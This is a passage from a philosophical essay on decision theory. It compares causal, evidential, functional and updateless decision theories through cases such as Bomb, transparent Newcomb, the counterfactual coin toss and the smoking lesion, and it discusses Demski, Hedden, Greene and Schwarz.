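Another commenter suspects that the case is persuasive because it involves burning to death and a probability too small to imagine. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, a policy of taking Left even if she sees the fine has an expected cost of 0.05 × $1,000 = $50, and a policy of taking Right if she sees it has an expected cost of 0.95 × $100 = $95. Once the agent sees the fine, taking Left is certain to cost her $900 more than taking Right. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore rules out taking the fine, just as it rules out taking the bomb. Anyone who objects to taking the bomb but not to taking the fine is reacting to the size of the loss, and needs a different principle.

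### A way of putting agents into the problem

In his comments on MacAskill's post, Demski replies that Bomb as stated leaves out part of the problem. MacAskill describes the case from the point of view of someone who already knows where the bomb is, but he also gives the predictor's error rate, which implies that things could have gone otherwise. Demski holds that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a well-specified way to put agents into it. He calls this the "construction" and judges agents by how well they cope with all of it. The construction of Bomb includes the simulation and the predictor's rare errors, and agents who would take Left do better in it.

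He compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter compares Bomb to pointing at the victims of a plane crash and calling them fools for boarding. These comparisons support having the policy, but they don't address the choice the agent still has to make. The gambler has already lost and the passengers can't get off, but the agent in Bomb can still avoid the bomb by paying $100. She is more like a gambler who has lost but hasn't yet paid and can't be forced to, as in Nesov's coin-toss case.

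Demski commented on a draft of the post, proposing to judge choices by their expected utility on the agent's prior beliefs. MacAskill replied in the published version that this gives silly results. Suppose an agent used to think that she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tried both and found that she prefers hummus. He says that, judged by her prior, she should choose avocado. Demski's answer is that her prior ranks policies, and a policy can respond to what she learns. If she began with a 70% credence that she would prefer avocado, a policy of always choosing it had a 70% chance of getting her the sandwich she likes better, whereas a policy of tasting both and choosing her favourite was certain to. So the prior favours hummus for someone who has found that she prefers it. This answers the objection because, unlike in Bomb, nobody is predicting her choice.

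Demski adds that a follower of FDT gives seeing the bomb hardly any weight when she chooses a policy, because the problem stipulates that she will hardly ever see it. Bentham's Bulldog gives a case where this defence doesn't apply. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes the agent only if he expects that, thirty years after waking, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. If being awake is worth *W* to her and losing the leg reduces that value by *L*, a policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (W − L) and a policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting is the better policy unless losing the leg would cancel nearly everything she gains by waking. Nearly all agents with this policy wake up, live for thirty years, and then have to cut off a leg, so the situation isn't rare for them.

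The blogger thinks it is crazy to cut, since by then she is certainly awake. But the case has the same structure as Parfit's, with a leg instead of $1,000 and thirty years instead of a short drive. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay, and not only because she promised to, has to explain why this agent should keep her leg. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't have to explain this, because he thinks neither agent has any reason to give up anything.

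### Decision points and decision problems

Demski has since turned his demand for a construction into a formal definition. A *decision point* consists of an agent's beliefs and preferences at a moment, together with the acts available to her. (For followers of CDT, the beliefs must include some about causes.) A *decision procedure* is a function that takes a decision point and returns an act. A *decision problem* is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, along with the utility the agent gets in it. The function may involve chance. The transparent Newcomb problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, looks like this:

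1. Ask the procedure what it would do on seeing the large box full.
2. If the answer is to leave the small box, fill the large one with probability 0.99. Otherwise, fill it with probability 0.01.
3. Show the procedure the boxes, and carry out the act it returns.
4. Return the resulting world and the agent's payoff.

A problem can depend on what the procedure chooses at any number of decision points, but not on how the procedure works. On this definition, what most philosophers call a decision problem is only a decision point. A decision point is enough for giving advice, but someone designing an agent needs to know what will happen to it. Suppose somebody had left the bomb in Bomb's box by chance. A follower of CDT or EDT would say the agent faces the same decision as before. Under Demski's definition, the two stories share a decision point but are different problems, because in the second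 one nobody consults the agent's procedure beforehand.

The definition also avoids MacAskill's objection that there is no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours wouldn't. It might be computing something different, or "−" might mean "positive" in that country. He thinks nothing about the machine itself determines which. The question doesn't arise in Demski's definition, because the problem uses the agent's own procedure. But it does arise when we model a real predictor and have to decide whether he is consulting that procedure.

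In another of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor looks only at the agent's nationality. In the natural model, the agent's nationality determines what is in the box before she applies her decision procedure, so she does better by taking both boxes, whatever her procedure. Demski had already said in his comments that he wasn't sure one-boxing was right when the predictor is this crude. MacAskill thinks taking both boxes here gives up much of the motivation for FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction.

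### Two kinds of calibration

Demski argues that one advantage of this definition is that it shows when a procedure doesn't fit a problem. It seems unfair to give an agent a false description of her situation and then blame her theory for the result. He calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when that procedure is used in it, and he makes this precise in two ways.

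Let P(w) be the probability that the problem returns the world *w* when a given procedure is put into it, and let b(w) be the probability that the procedure is told to give to *w*. In *observation calibration*, each consultation comes with an observation *x*, and

b(w) = P(w | x)

whenever *x* has some chance of occurring. In *subjective-state calibration*, what the agent receives is an entire state of belief, and

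b(w) = P(w | the procedure is consulted in belief state b)

The supplied utilities must be accurate too. The two conditions differ in what they let a predictor imagine. Under observation calibration, he can ask what the agent would do on seeing a full box even when no such box exists. He need only give her the beliefs that would be correct if she did see one. Under subjective-state calibration, an agent who is certain of a full box that isn't there has a false belief, so the problem isn't calibrated for her. He can tell her only that she *seems* to see a full box, and her credence that there is one must match how often there is one when she seems to see it, so she has to allow that she may exist only in his imagination.

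### The lesion and the full box

In the smoking lesion, the cancer rates were 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and the agent is told that 90% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers have it. She then thinks her risk of cancer is about 89% if she smokes and 11% if she doesn't.

If all the agents in this problem follow CDT, they smoke whether or not they have the lesion. Half of them have it, so their risk of cancer is 50%, not 89%. If they all follow EDT, they all abstain, and half of them still have the lesion. They give up $1,000 worth of smoking to reach a risk of 11%, but their risk is still 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares had noticed that the correlation would vanish if everyone followed EDT. Demski points out that it also vanishes if everyone follows CDT, so neither kind of agent can face the problem with accurate beliefs.

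If an EDT follower has accurate beliefs and is certain to smoke, the probability of her abstaining is zero, so probabilities conditional on abstaining are undefined. Her choice would depend on how one resolves this. One remedy that Demski likes is to suppose that her hand trembles, so that she takes each act at least occasionally. If the trembling is unrelated to the lesion, her risk of cancer is 50% whether she smokes or abstains, and she smokes.

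The transparent Newcomb problem is observation-calibrated for every procedure. An agent who would take both boxes seldom sees the large box full, but when she does, she is right to believe that it is full. We can therefore compare the averages for any procedures. Agents who leave the small box only when the large one is full average $990,010, and those who always take both average $11,000, which match the ex ante values given earlier. Bomb is also observation-calibrated, and procedures that take Left have the better average as long as *D* is below $10²⁶. Observation-calibration favours UDT as a condition, because a procedure's average in a problem is the ex ante value of its policy.

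Subjective-state calibration is more favourable to theories on which the agent updates before choosing. The predictor always asks about a full box, so the agent always has the experience of seeming to see one, if only in his imagination. If she would leave the small box, he imagines her once in every run of the problem, and she really sees a full box in 99% of runs. If she counts each consultation, as a follower of CDT should, her credence that she is imaginary is 1/1.99, or about 50%. If she is imaginary, leaving the small box raises the real agent's expected payoff by $979,020, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. By CDT's standard, leaving is therefore better by about $491,000, and the best act agrees with the best policy.

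The same condition doesn't settle Bomb, because CDT approves of both policies. An agent who would take Left hardly ever meets a real bomb, so when she seems to see one, she should be almost certain that the predictor is imagining her. If she said "Right", he would put a bomb in the real agent's Left box, and the real agent would still take Left. CDT therefore approves of taking Left. But an agent who would take Right meets a real bomb in almost every run, so she is only 50% confident that she is imaginary. By saying "Left" she would save $100 if she were imaginary and die if she were real. CDT therefore approves of taking Right too, just as it approved of picking B on both days in the case with the two letters.

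| | Smoking lesion | Transparent boxes | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation calibration | Fails for followers of CDT and of EDT | Holds for every procedure | UDT |
| Subjective-state calibration | Fails for the same reason | Holds only if the agent allows that she may be imaginary | Theories on which she updates |

Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. Nearly any problem that meets the second condition can be rewritten to meet observation calibration, but the reverse seems to require limits on what predictors may do. He allows that this impression may be mistaken. The second condition also has an odd consequence. If a predictor imagined the agent seeing a full box a thousand times and did nothing with the results, that might change what she ought to believe when she sees one, whereas under observation calibration it wouldn't.

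When a problem isn't calibrated for a procedure, Demski usually counts this in the procedure's favour, since a procedure can't do badly in a situation it will never face. He admits there are exceptions. For example, if the predictor were perfect, an agent who would take both boxes could never face a full one, and that would hardly count in her favour.

### Advice for people who don't know themselves

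The calibration conditions require an agent to be right about, among other things, how she behaves. David Lewis rejected a similar requirement. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), he argued that Newcomb's problem and cases like it show that a theory of rational choice must take account of causes. Some defenders of EDT answer the smoking case with what is now called the tickle defence, which appeals to the agent's awareness of her own urge to smoke. According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the general idea is that sophisticated agents can break the correlation between their acts and the state of the world by introspecting on their beliefs and desires. EDT would then agree with CDT.

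The defence assumes that the agent knows herself well. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the assumptions, including that her choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, that she knows this, and that she is sufficiently aware of all three. Lewis accepted that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes this kind of self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also be able to specify what is rational for an agent who is only partly rational.

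Suppose a woman has read about the lesion. She can't tell whether her fondness for cigarettes is the kind the lesion causes, or whether she makes decisions the way most smokers do. Her doctor can still tell her that smoking won't harm her and that she may as well enjoy it. That is good advice even if she is wrong about how likely she is to take it.

Demski thinks Lewis's attitude makes sense for someone giving advice, but not for a designer, who wouldn't deliberately build in a flaw. He also thinks it is a mistake to fault a theory for what happens when its follower has been misinformed. He grants that real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances and that learning from evidence doesn't always correct their mistakes, so he would like to eventually replace calibration with a more realistic account of what an agent can learn. He points out that even an agent who can't introspect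 should learn over time how she tends to behave, and that this is enough for the tickle defence.

Demski is right that we can't fairly score a theory by its results when the agent has been given false beliefs, but Lewis wasn't scoring results. When we ask whether it was rational for the student to work for her exam, we go by her own estimate that she had a 90% chance of passing if she studied. If that estimate was wrong and she would have failed anyway, she was unlucky or misinformed, but she didn't choose badly. A decision point contains everything we need to judge a choice in this way, whether or not the beliefs in it are accurate. Those beliefs need to be calibrated only when we compare how well procedures do.

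### What the definition settles

Demski claims that leaving the small box is simply better, whichever question one is asking, for anyone who prefers observation calibration and agrees to judge procedures by their average performance. The first condition is a technical choice, and his reasons for it are respectable, but the split theorist disputes the second. She agrees that procedures that leave the small box do better on average, but she denies that an *act* is rational because it belongs to the procedure with the best average. A procedure's average in a problem is the ex ante value of its policy, so anyone who agrees to judge by averages has already agreed that policies come first. Demski has chosen one of her two questions and given an unusually precise account of it, but he hasn't shown that the other is confused.

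Bentham's Bulldog makes the opposite choice just as quickly. He takes decision theories to be about which decisions are wise when one makes them, not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. This is a reasonable way to use the term, but it doesn't show that taking Left is irrational, just as Demski's definition doesn't show that it is rational.

Demski's definition defeats one argument against FDT. MacAskill says that he agrees with the spirit of judging theories by how much utility they achieve, and that FDT does very badly in Bomb by this standard, however one makes it precise. But averaging over the whole construction makes the standard precise, and on that average procedures that take Left do better for anyone who values her life at less than $10²⁶. They do worse only if one counts just the runs with a bomb, which include nearly everyone who would take Right and almost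 nobody who would take Left. So a critic of FDT has to argue from Guaranteed Payoffs itself and can't claim that the utility achieved supports it.

Demski still has to give the agent facing the bomb a reason to care about an average over runs that she knows she isn't in. The definition can't provide one, since it only specifies what counts as doing well in the problem as a whole. He would have to show that she is flawed as an agent if she judges each act by the situation in which she performs it.

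## Whether an agent's earlier and later choices share one aim

Before the coin toss, an agent hopes she will pay on tails, but once she sees tails, she wants to keep her dollar. If one agent has both attitudes, she seems to be at odds with herself, and Demski would see this as a flaw. But perhaps there are two deciders who want different things, and their disagreement would then be no more irrational than one between neighbours.

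### Alice, Bob and Clare

*You're Not One "You"* develops this idea with a three-person version of the coin toss. Alice decides whether to accept the game. On heads, Bob receives $2 if the predictor expects that Clare would pay on tails. On tails, Clare chooses whether to pay $1. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves.

Alice wants Clare to pay, because the game is then worth 50 cents on average to the people Alice cares about. Bob also wants Clare to pay. Clare has nothing to gain, so she refuses, and few people would call her irrational. On the essay's view, the game for one player has the same structure. Alice is the agent before the toss, Bob is the agent who sees heads, and Clare is the agent who sees tails. We usually call them one person, but each may aim to benefit only the people she could still become, and Clare can no longer become Bob.

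Paying for a way to precommit then looks less foolish than defenders of FDT suggest. According to the essay, Alice is like anyone who needs help from someone with different interests, so she has good reason to want a contract.

The author doesn't conclude that Clare is right to refuse. He thinks the problem leaves open whose gains each decider should maximise. If an agent should maximise gains across her own possible futures, she should follow EDT. If she should maximise gains for everyone who runs her decision algorithm, judged ex ante, she should follow FDT. Comparing how well EDT and FDT agents do won't settle this, because one must first decide whose gains to count. He suspects that decision theory can't answer this question, since it takes an agent's goals as given.

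But the analogy with three people is slightly misleading. Suppose Clare cares about Bob as much as she cares about herself. If the coin has landed tails, Bob gets nothing whatever she does, and paying costs her $1, so caring about him gives her no reason to pay. To have a reason, she would have to care about what Bob could have expected *before* the toss. So Alice and Clare might care about the same people and still disagree, because Clare knows how the coin landed.

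### Rationality at a moment

Brian Hedden argues more generally against binding a person to her earlier point of view. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, he says that when we assess rationality, we should treat a person at different moments (different "time-slices") much as we treat different people. On his view, what someone ought to believe at a given time doesn't depend directly on what she believes at other times, and her opinions about her own past or future beliefs have no special authority over her. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* explains that this view rules out any basic requirement that someone could violate over time without being irrational at any particular moment.

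One of his arguments uses puzzles about personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds one perfect copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as either copy. But if the Los Angeles copy learns something new, we can work out what that copy should believe without settling that question, because we know what evidence the copy has.

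Another argument uses a story by Frank Arntzenius. A coin toss determines whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, the guardians replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains when she arrives. Suppose she goes by the mountains. On the way, she is certain of her route. After arriving, she should think it only 50% likely that she came by the mountains, because she would have the same memory if she had come by sea. Yet if she updates by conditioning, she stays certain, since she has learned nothing that counts against her having taken that route. Hedden concludes that she should base her beliefs on the evidence she has now.

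Defenders of conditioning reply that someone who plans to violate it will accept bets that guarantee a loss. In Hedden's example, a woman thinks that *E* is 50% likely and that *H* is 75% likely given *E*. But if she learns *E*, she will give *H* a probability of only 65%. A bookmaker offers her three bets and adds a cent or two to encourage her to accept them.

| | *E* and *H* | *E* without *H* | Not *E* |
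|---|---|---|---|
| First bet, offered at the start | $25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Second bet, offered at the start | $5 | $5 | −$5 |
| Third bet, offered if she learns *E* | −$35 | $65 | No bet |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks fair to her when she accepts it, but together they cost her $5 whatever happens. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between her earlier and later selves. Many philosophers don't think two prisoners who both defect are irrational, and Hedden says the same about the two selves. He grants that the selves, unlike the prisoners, presumably care about each other, but he thinks they conflict because they disagree about how to serve their shared interests. This explanation fits an unselfish Clare better than the idea that she and Alice want different things.

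Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, applies the view to action. His examples include Parfit's Russian nobleman, a left-winger of 20 who expects to be a right-winger by the time he inherits $100,000 at 60. He can commit $50,000 of it to left-wing causes now, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to donate, whatever he does at the other, so he makes both gifts, though at both ages he would rather keep the money than make two gifts that cancel out. Hedden denies that this is irrational. In his view, a person's options are the decisions she can make now, and a sequence of acts isn't one of them because it needs the cooperation of her later selves.

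If Hedden is right, the resolute hitchhiker's plan to pay does not by itself give her a reason to pay. But his argument is less of a problem for UDT and Meacham's theory, because neither requires an agent to obey an earlier self. An agent who came into existence a second ago could use a suitable prior to rank policies, then do what the best one prescribes given her present evidence.

Hedden thinks any body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief. In the simplest version of his view, there is a single rational prior *P*, and someone whose total evidence is *E* should believe *H* to degree P(H | E). He uses this view to explain what is wrong with a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. At most one of the physicist's opinions fits the evidence, so we can criticise him without requiring his beliefs to be consistent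 over time. A defender of UDT could use the same *P* to rank policies. She would still be choosing among single decisions, as Hedden requires, and would use policies only to rank them. She would disagree with him only if he added that agents must rank acts by their updated beliefs, which is the point in dispute.

### Choices with a shared purpose

Demski defends the opposite view by asking what makes a set of choices the choices of one agent. He starts with living things. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. A creature's parts sometimes work against each other, but they mostly serve common purposes, which leads us to see an agent there. Good advice should serve an agent's purposes, so it shouldn't set some of the agent's decisions against others. A split theorist does this when she advises Alice to bind Clare and advises Clare to refuse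 if she can.

Demski proposes a test for this kind of conflict. An agent's decisions conflict if some other way of choosing would be better according to its preferences at one decision point and no worse according to its preferences at any other. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. He presents this test as only one possible way to make the idea precise.

The test works best in a variant that a commenter on *You're Not One "You"* calls the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In this variant, with the stakes of the smaller game, someone asks the agent for $1 whichever way the coin lands, and gives her $2 if the predictor expects she would have paid had it landed the other way.

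| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, paying on tails | $2 | −$1 |
| Original game, refusing | $0 | $0 |
| Variant, always paying | $1 | $1 |
| Variant, always refusing | $0 | $0 |

In the variant, a follower of CDT refuses to pay whether the coin lands heads or tails, because paying won't cause her to receive the $2. Yet either way, she can see that she would be better off as someone who always pays. By Demski's test, her decisions conflict.

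In the original game, the agent prefers a policy of paying before the coin is tossed, but prefers to refuse once it lands tails, so neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other. In Nesov's version, she first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. If she has nothing to decide on heads, her only decision point is on tails, where she prefers to refuse. Taken literally, the test then counts against paying. It also favours taking both full boxes, provided the agent is sure she isn't imaginary.

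So the test supports the unity view where the agent gains on both sides of the coin, but not in the cases people disagree about. Even the variant is not a clear argument against updating, because a follower of EDT who sees tails may treat paying as evidence that she would also have paid on heads. She then expects to receive the $2, so she pays while giving heads no weight.

Demski also sketches a range of positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing. These positions divide the possible worlds into groups, with the divisions representing the agent's uncertainty about what to care about. A policy is acceptable if no other policy is better in one group and at least as good in the rest. With only one group, the agent considers only the overall average, as in UDT, and must pay on tails. If the heads worlds and the tails worlds form separate groups, paying is better in one and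 worse in the other, so she may refuse. Demski thinks that with fine enough groups she would update on everything.

He calls this picture unfinished, and the variant shows a gap in it. Even if the heads worlds and the tails worlds form separate groups, always paying beats always refusing in both, so the agent isn't free to refuse every time. But a follower of CDT who updates on everything would refuse every time. The transparent boxes raise a further difficulty, because the agent's policy affects how likely she is to find herself in a world with a full box.

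### Caring about this world

Demski's sketch allows an agent to refuse on tails if she wants things to go well in the real world and doesn't care about a world that might have been. Another defender of UDT suggests that many people may find the theory's advice bizarre because they seem to care especially about themselves and the world they are in. UDT doesn't accommodate such values, as the case of the selfish agent in Bomb showed, and its defenders don't know how to add them without losing what they like about the theory.

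If people's values are like this, they may be rational to refuse, while an agent who cares equally about all possible worlds may be rational to pay. This would explain why thoughtful people disagree about whether to pay. It would also mean that UDT isn't the right theory for every agent, which is a large concession for defenders of the unity view to make.

The suggestion also raises problems for the other side. If the agent may refuse to pay after tails because she cares only about this world, then the hitchhiker, who is already safe in this world, may refuse too. The paper that presents the three-person version accepts this. The agent can also foresee that her values will change. Before the toss, she cares about what happens on both heads and tails, and afterwards she cares only about the side that came up. If she could alter herself beforehand, she would make herself go on caring about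 both. Split theorists can accept this, just as they accept that CDT may recommend its own replacement.

It is also hard to say whether the agent's values or her beliefs have changed. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, compares updating to a change in the agent's utility function, because an agent who updates stops trying to do well in one of the worlds. She multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, so giving heads a probability of zero has the same effect on her choice as giving zero utility to everything that happens on heads. Both sides agree that she should believe the coin landed tails, but they disagree about whether she should still give weight to how she would have fared on heads.

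### What the policy chooser is supposed not to know

If she should, she needs to know how much weight to give it. To follow CDT or EDT, she needs only her current beliefs and preferences, but to follow UDT she also needs a prior. Demski admits that this is a drawback, because his definition of a decision problem doesn't supply a prior.

A commenter on *You're Not One "You"* asks the more basic question of why an agent who chooses one policy for her whole life should maximise expected utility. One of the usual arguments for maximising it is that someone who doesn't will make choices that fit together badly. But this agent makes only one decision, so she has no others to make it fit with. A defender of UDT therefore needs another reason for ranking policies by their expected utility.

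For a fair coin, one half seems a natural prior probability for heads. The right prior is less obvious if the game depends on whether the trillionth digit of π is even, because the digit is fixed and the agent could look it up. She should refuse to pay if her prior already includes the answer and the answer goes against her, but she should pay if her prior doesn't include it. A defender of UDT must therefore say how much mathematics the policy chooser knows. One participant in the debate would have agents update on the results of computations but not on observations, so that they pay when the game uses a coin and refuse when it uses a digit. He accepts that this gives up some possible gains.

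Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, raises a different problem, using Nesov's sums of $100 and $10,000. Suppose the stranger returns every week and makes the same request, citing the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, he would have paid her every week instead. The agent's prior hasn't changed, so under UDT she pays every time. After a hundred weeks she has handed over $10,000, knowing all along that the coin landed tails. Many people who would happily make the first payment will have doubts by then, and perhaps sooner if the bet depends on a digit of π instead of a coin.

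A prior can also include strange possibilities. Demski imagines a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse offers like the coin toss everywhere else. In the game with the smaller stakes, a policy of paying is worth 50 cents if the agent is on Earth. If she initially gives the lizard world a one-in-a-million chance, a reward of more than about $500,000 makes refusing the better policy. She should then refuse on Earth, even when she can see that there are no lizards. Someone who has to learn what the world is like must start with a broad prior, which may well include such possibilities. People who say that followers of UDT pay on tails usually assume that the prior fits the story and includes nothing else.

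Demski's remedy is to let the agent improve her prior. According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the original idea was that an agent should revise her prior when she becomes aware of a possibility she hadn't considered, or when she thinks more carefully about how to choose priors. Demski supports revision with a thought experiment in which designers know exactly what people value but can't decide between two candidates for the human prior, one of which would lead to catastrophe. The designers would want their machine to find out which prior is right rather than keep averaging over both. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors.

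Demski also considers a rule under which the agent follows UDT with a prior that lags behind her evidence but eventually takes in every fact. She would make some payments on the single toss and then stop. If the stranger used a new coin each week, Demski would want her to learn to pay. He uses this rule mainly to show that UDT and learning can conflict, and doesn't insist on it.

In a dialogue by Demski, an imaginary critic objects that any such updating gives the agent a reason to prevent it. Under UDT, she departs from what is best in her present situation only when her prior gives her a good reason, and if she updated, she would be ignoring that reason. Demski replies that a reason is only as good as the prior it comes from, and that an agent with a poor prior might choose to replace that prior anyway. This seems right, but a defender of UDT then has to explain why an agent should revise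 her prior when she discovers a new possibility, but not when she discovers that the coin landed tails.

### Information and commitment

Soto doubts that there is a simple general answer. An agent can let her choice depend on a fact and so adapt to her circumstances, or she can act on a policy that also serves her in the cases where the fact turns out otherwise. She can't have both advantages for the same fact and the same choice.

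He illustrates this with the game of chicken. Two players want different things, and each can hold out or give way. If both hold out, they get the worst result. Suppose one player will give way whenever she sees the other holding out. If he knows this, he will hold out and win. She might therefore do better by committing to hold out before she finds out what he will do. Even thinking about him is risky, since she may conclude that he will hold out, and then she would give way. But if both players commit early, they end up in the conflict they both wanted to avoid. Each may have chosen the best policy according to a prior based on too little information.

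Soto objects to the idea that the agent could learn everything and then use only the facts that help her. Her choice of which facts to use, he argues, would itself depend on what she had learned, and if it didn't, she would just be following a policy she had settled in advance. Some defenders of UDT think he makes their agent sound afraid of information. They think learning can't normally harm an agent who follows UDT, because she can still coordinate with the selves she would have been had things gone differently. Soto agrees that what matters is whether she lets her *acts* depend on what she learns, but she still has to decide that using her prior.

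An agent can update on some facts and not others, but then "UDT" names a family of theories that differ over which facts she updates on. Soto calls this a free parameter, and the three-person version uses the same phrase for the question of whom to maximise for. The two questions are closely related, since an agent who updates on tails also stops maximising for the person who would have seen heads.

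A defender of the unity view would have to explain why the agent who sees tails should give weight to heads, without assuming that she should judge from Alice's position, to persuade a split theorist. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma comes closest to providing such an explanation, because an agent who always refuses to pay in it is worse off however the coin lands. But a policy of paying benefits her on tails too in that game, unlike in the original.

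Defenders of the unity view need a principled way to revise a prior without also updating on the coin, so that the agent stops worrying about lizards but still pays on tails. If she updated on the coin, her best act would again conflict with her best policy. Defenders would have to reconsider if nobody could find such a method, and Demski regards the question of what to update on as open.

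## Whether theories can be ranked by how well their followers fare

If a decision theory is meant to help people get what they want, one could compare theories by putting their followers into the same problems and seeing who gets more of it. This might seem to avoid arguments about priors and about whose gains to count. Defenders of the unity view often argue this way, but the argument is older than their theories. One-boxers usually do much better in Newcomb's problem, and they have long asked two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart.

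Followers of EDT also face the awkward question of why they aren't rich. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that in a world full of transparent Newcomb problems, followers of CDT and EDT both tend to end up poor. A follower of EDT may object that it is unfair to compare her with a richer agent who leaves the small box, because that agent chose in front of a full large box and she chose in front of an empty one. But a two-boxer can make the same objection about the original problem, where the one-boxer's large box was usually full and his own was usually empty.

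### Testing theories like medicines

Greene wants a theory whose success carries over from one problem to the next, and he proposes looking for it the way a pharmaceutical researcher looks for an effective drug. The researcher varies the treatment and measures the effect on the disease, while trying to keep everything else the same. It isn't her job to decide what counts as being ill. Similarly, a decision theorist can vary either the act or the theory an agent follows, and then measure how much the agent gets of whatever she values. These are thought experiments, so the theorist works out the results from the description of the case.

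This approach starts with results and leaves the foundations for later, whereas decision theorists more often start from axioms about rational preference. Greene follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives a player no reason to prefer either side, so she should pick at random and will win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better than that. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, however one justifies it.

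This is hard to apply to decision problems because they usually describe what an agent believes, and beliefs alone don't determine what anyone earns. In Nozick's original description of Newcomb's problem, the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, but that doesn't imply that one-boxers get rich. To work out who does, we have to suppose that a predictor she trusts to be right 99% of the time really is right that often. Greene calls this an idealised experimental resolution of the problem, and it serves much the same purpose as Demski's calibration. He allows that some problems may have no such resolution, but thinks the results should count when there is one.

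Greene thinks a successful theory should recommend taking one box, and smoking too, since neither an agent's choice nor her theory affects whether she has the smoking lesion. It should also recommend paying $1 for the random coin that Death can't predict, because people who buy it survive more often.

Several of these verdicts depend on varying the theory rather than the act. Greene argues for doing this on the grounds that false beliefs, poor abilities and bad luck can all keep someone from getting what she wants, and it would be odd if being rational could too. On this reasoning, among people with the same beliefs, abilities and luck, those who do best should be the most rational.

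### Rewards for irrationality

Wolfgang Schwarz doesn't find this odd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that grew out of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, he describes it as standard lore among decision theorists that being irrational is sometimes an advantage. In one example, another case of blackmail, Stormy threatens to publish Donald's secret because she expects him to pay, although publishing it would expose her too. If she thought he was irrational enough to ruin them both, she would leave him alone. Schwarz thinks it would still be insane for Donald to refuse once the threat has arrived, at least if the price is low and he will never be in such a situation again.

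He thinks the same of people who leave the $1,000 in front of a full box. They make a mistake, and the predictor puts a million dollars in the box because he expects them to make it. Their earnings therefore don't show whether they chose well.

Greene objects to describing this as the predictor rewarding irrationality. The predictor rewards people he expects to take one box, and he would do so whether or not taking one box were rational. A causal theorist should therefore accept that rational agents end up worse off, and not suggest that someone has rigged the contest against them. Greene is right about this, but Schwarz's argument still holds. If an irrational choice can earn the reward, earning it doesn't prove that a choice was rational. The argument doesn't prove that one-boxing is irrational either, and Schwarz acknowledges that neither side can establish its verdict on blackmail from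 neutral premises.

He also suggests a different way to design someone who resists blackmail, which is to change what she wants. If Donald were so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than pay, CDT would recommend refusing. Schwarz says he would design an agent for a world like ours to follow CDT and care what happens to other people. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but predictors like the one in that problem practically never turn up. This may be a good way to design agents, but it wouldn't satisfy Greene, who wants to know which theory best serves the goals an agent already has.

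### Three scores for one problem

Schwarz also doubts that followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT, because which group does better depends on how one measures success. There are at least three ways to score the choices in Newcomb's problem. Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

One can compare the *average earnings* of each theory's followers. As before, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

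One can instead consider the effect of *adopting a theory* before the prediction. If the theory recommends one-boxing, adopting it has the same effect as a device that binds the agent to take one box, and is worth $979,000 to her.

Finally, one can compare the *acts* available once the predictor has filled the boxes. Taking one box then leaves the agent $1,000 poorer than taking both would have.

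The first two scores agree here, but they disagree if the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, because no theory she adopts can then affect the forecast.

| Score | Prediction after the agent adopts her theory | Prediction before the agent's birth |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings of followers | One box, by $979,000 | One box, by $979,000 |
| Effect of adopting the theory | One box, by $979,000 | Two boxes, by $1,000 |
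| Effect of the act | Two boxes, by $1,000 | Two boxes, by $1,000 |

Greene uses the second score because he wants to know what a theory causes. He says that if the prediction is made before the agent is born, the experiment would test whatever produced her and not the theory she follows. His method therefore supports one-boxing in fewer cases than defenders of FDT would like.

Sorting 1,000 hypothetical one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers by what is in the large box shows how one group can earn more on average even though its choice lowers what each member earns.

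| | Large box full | Large box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

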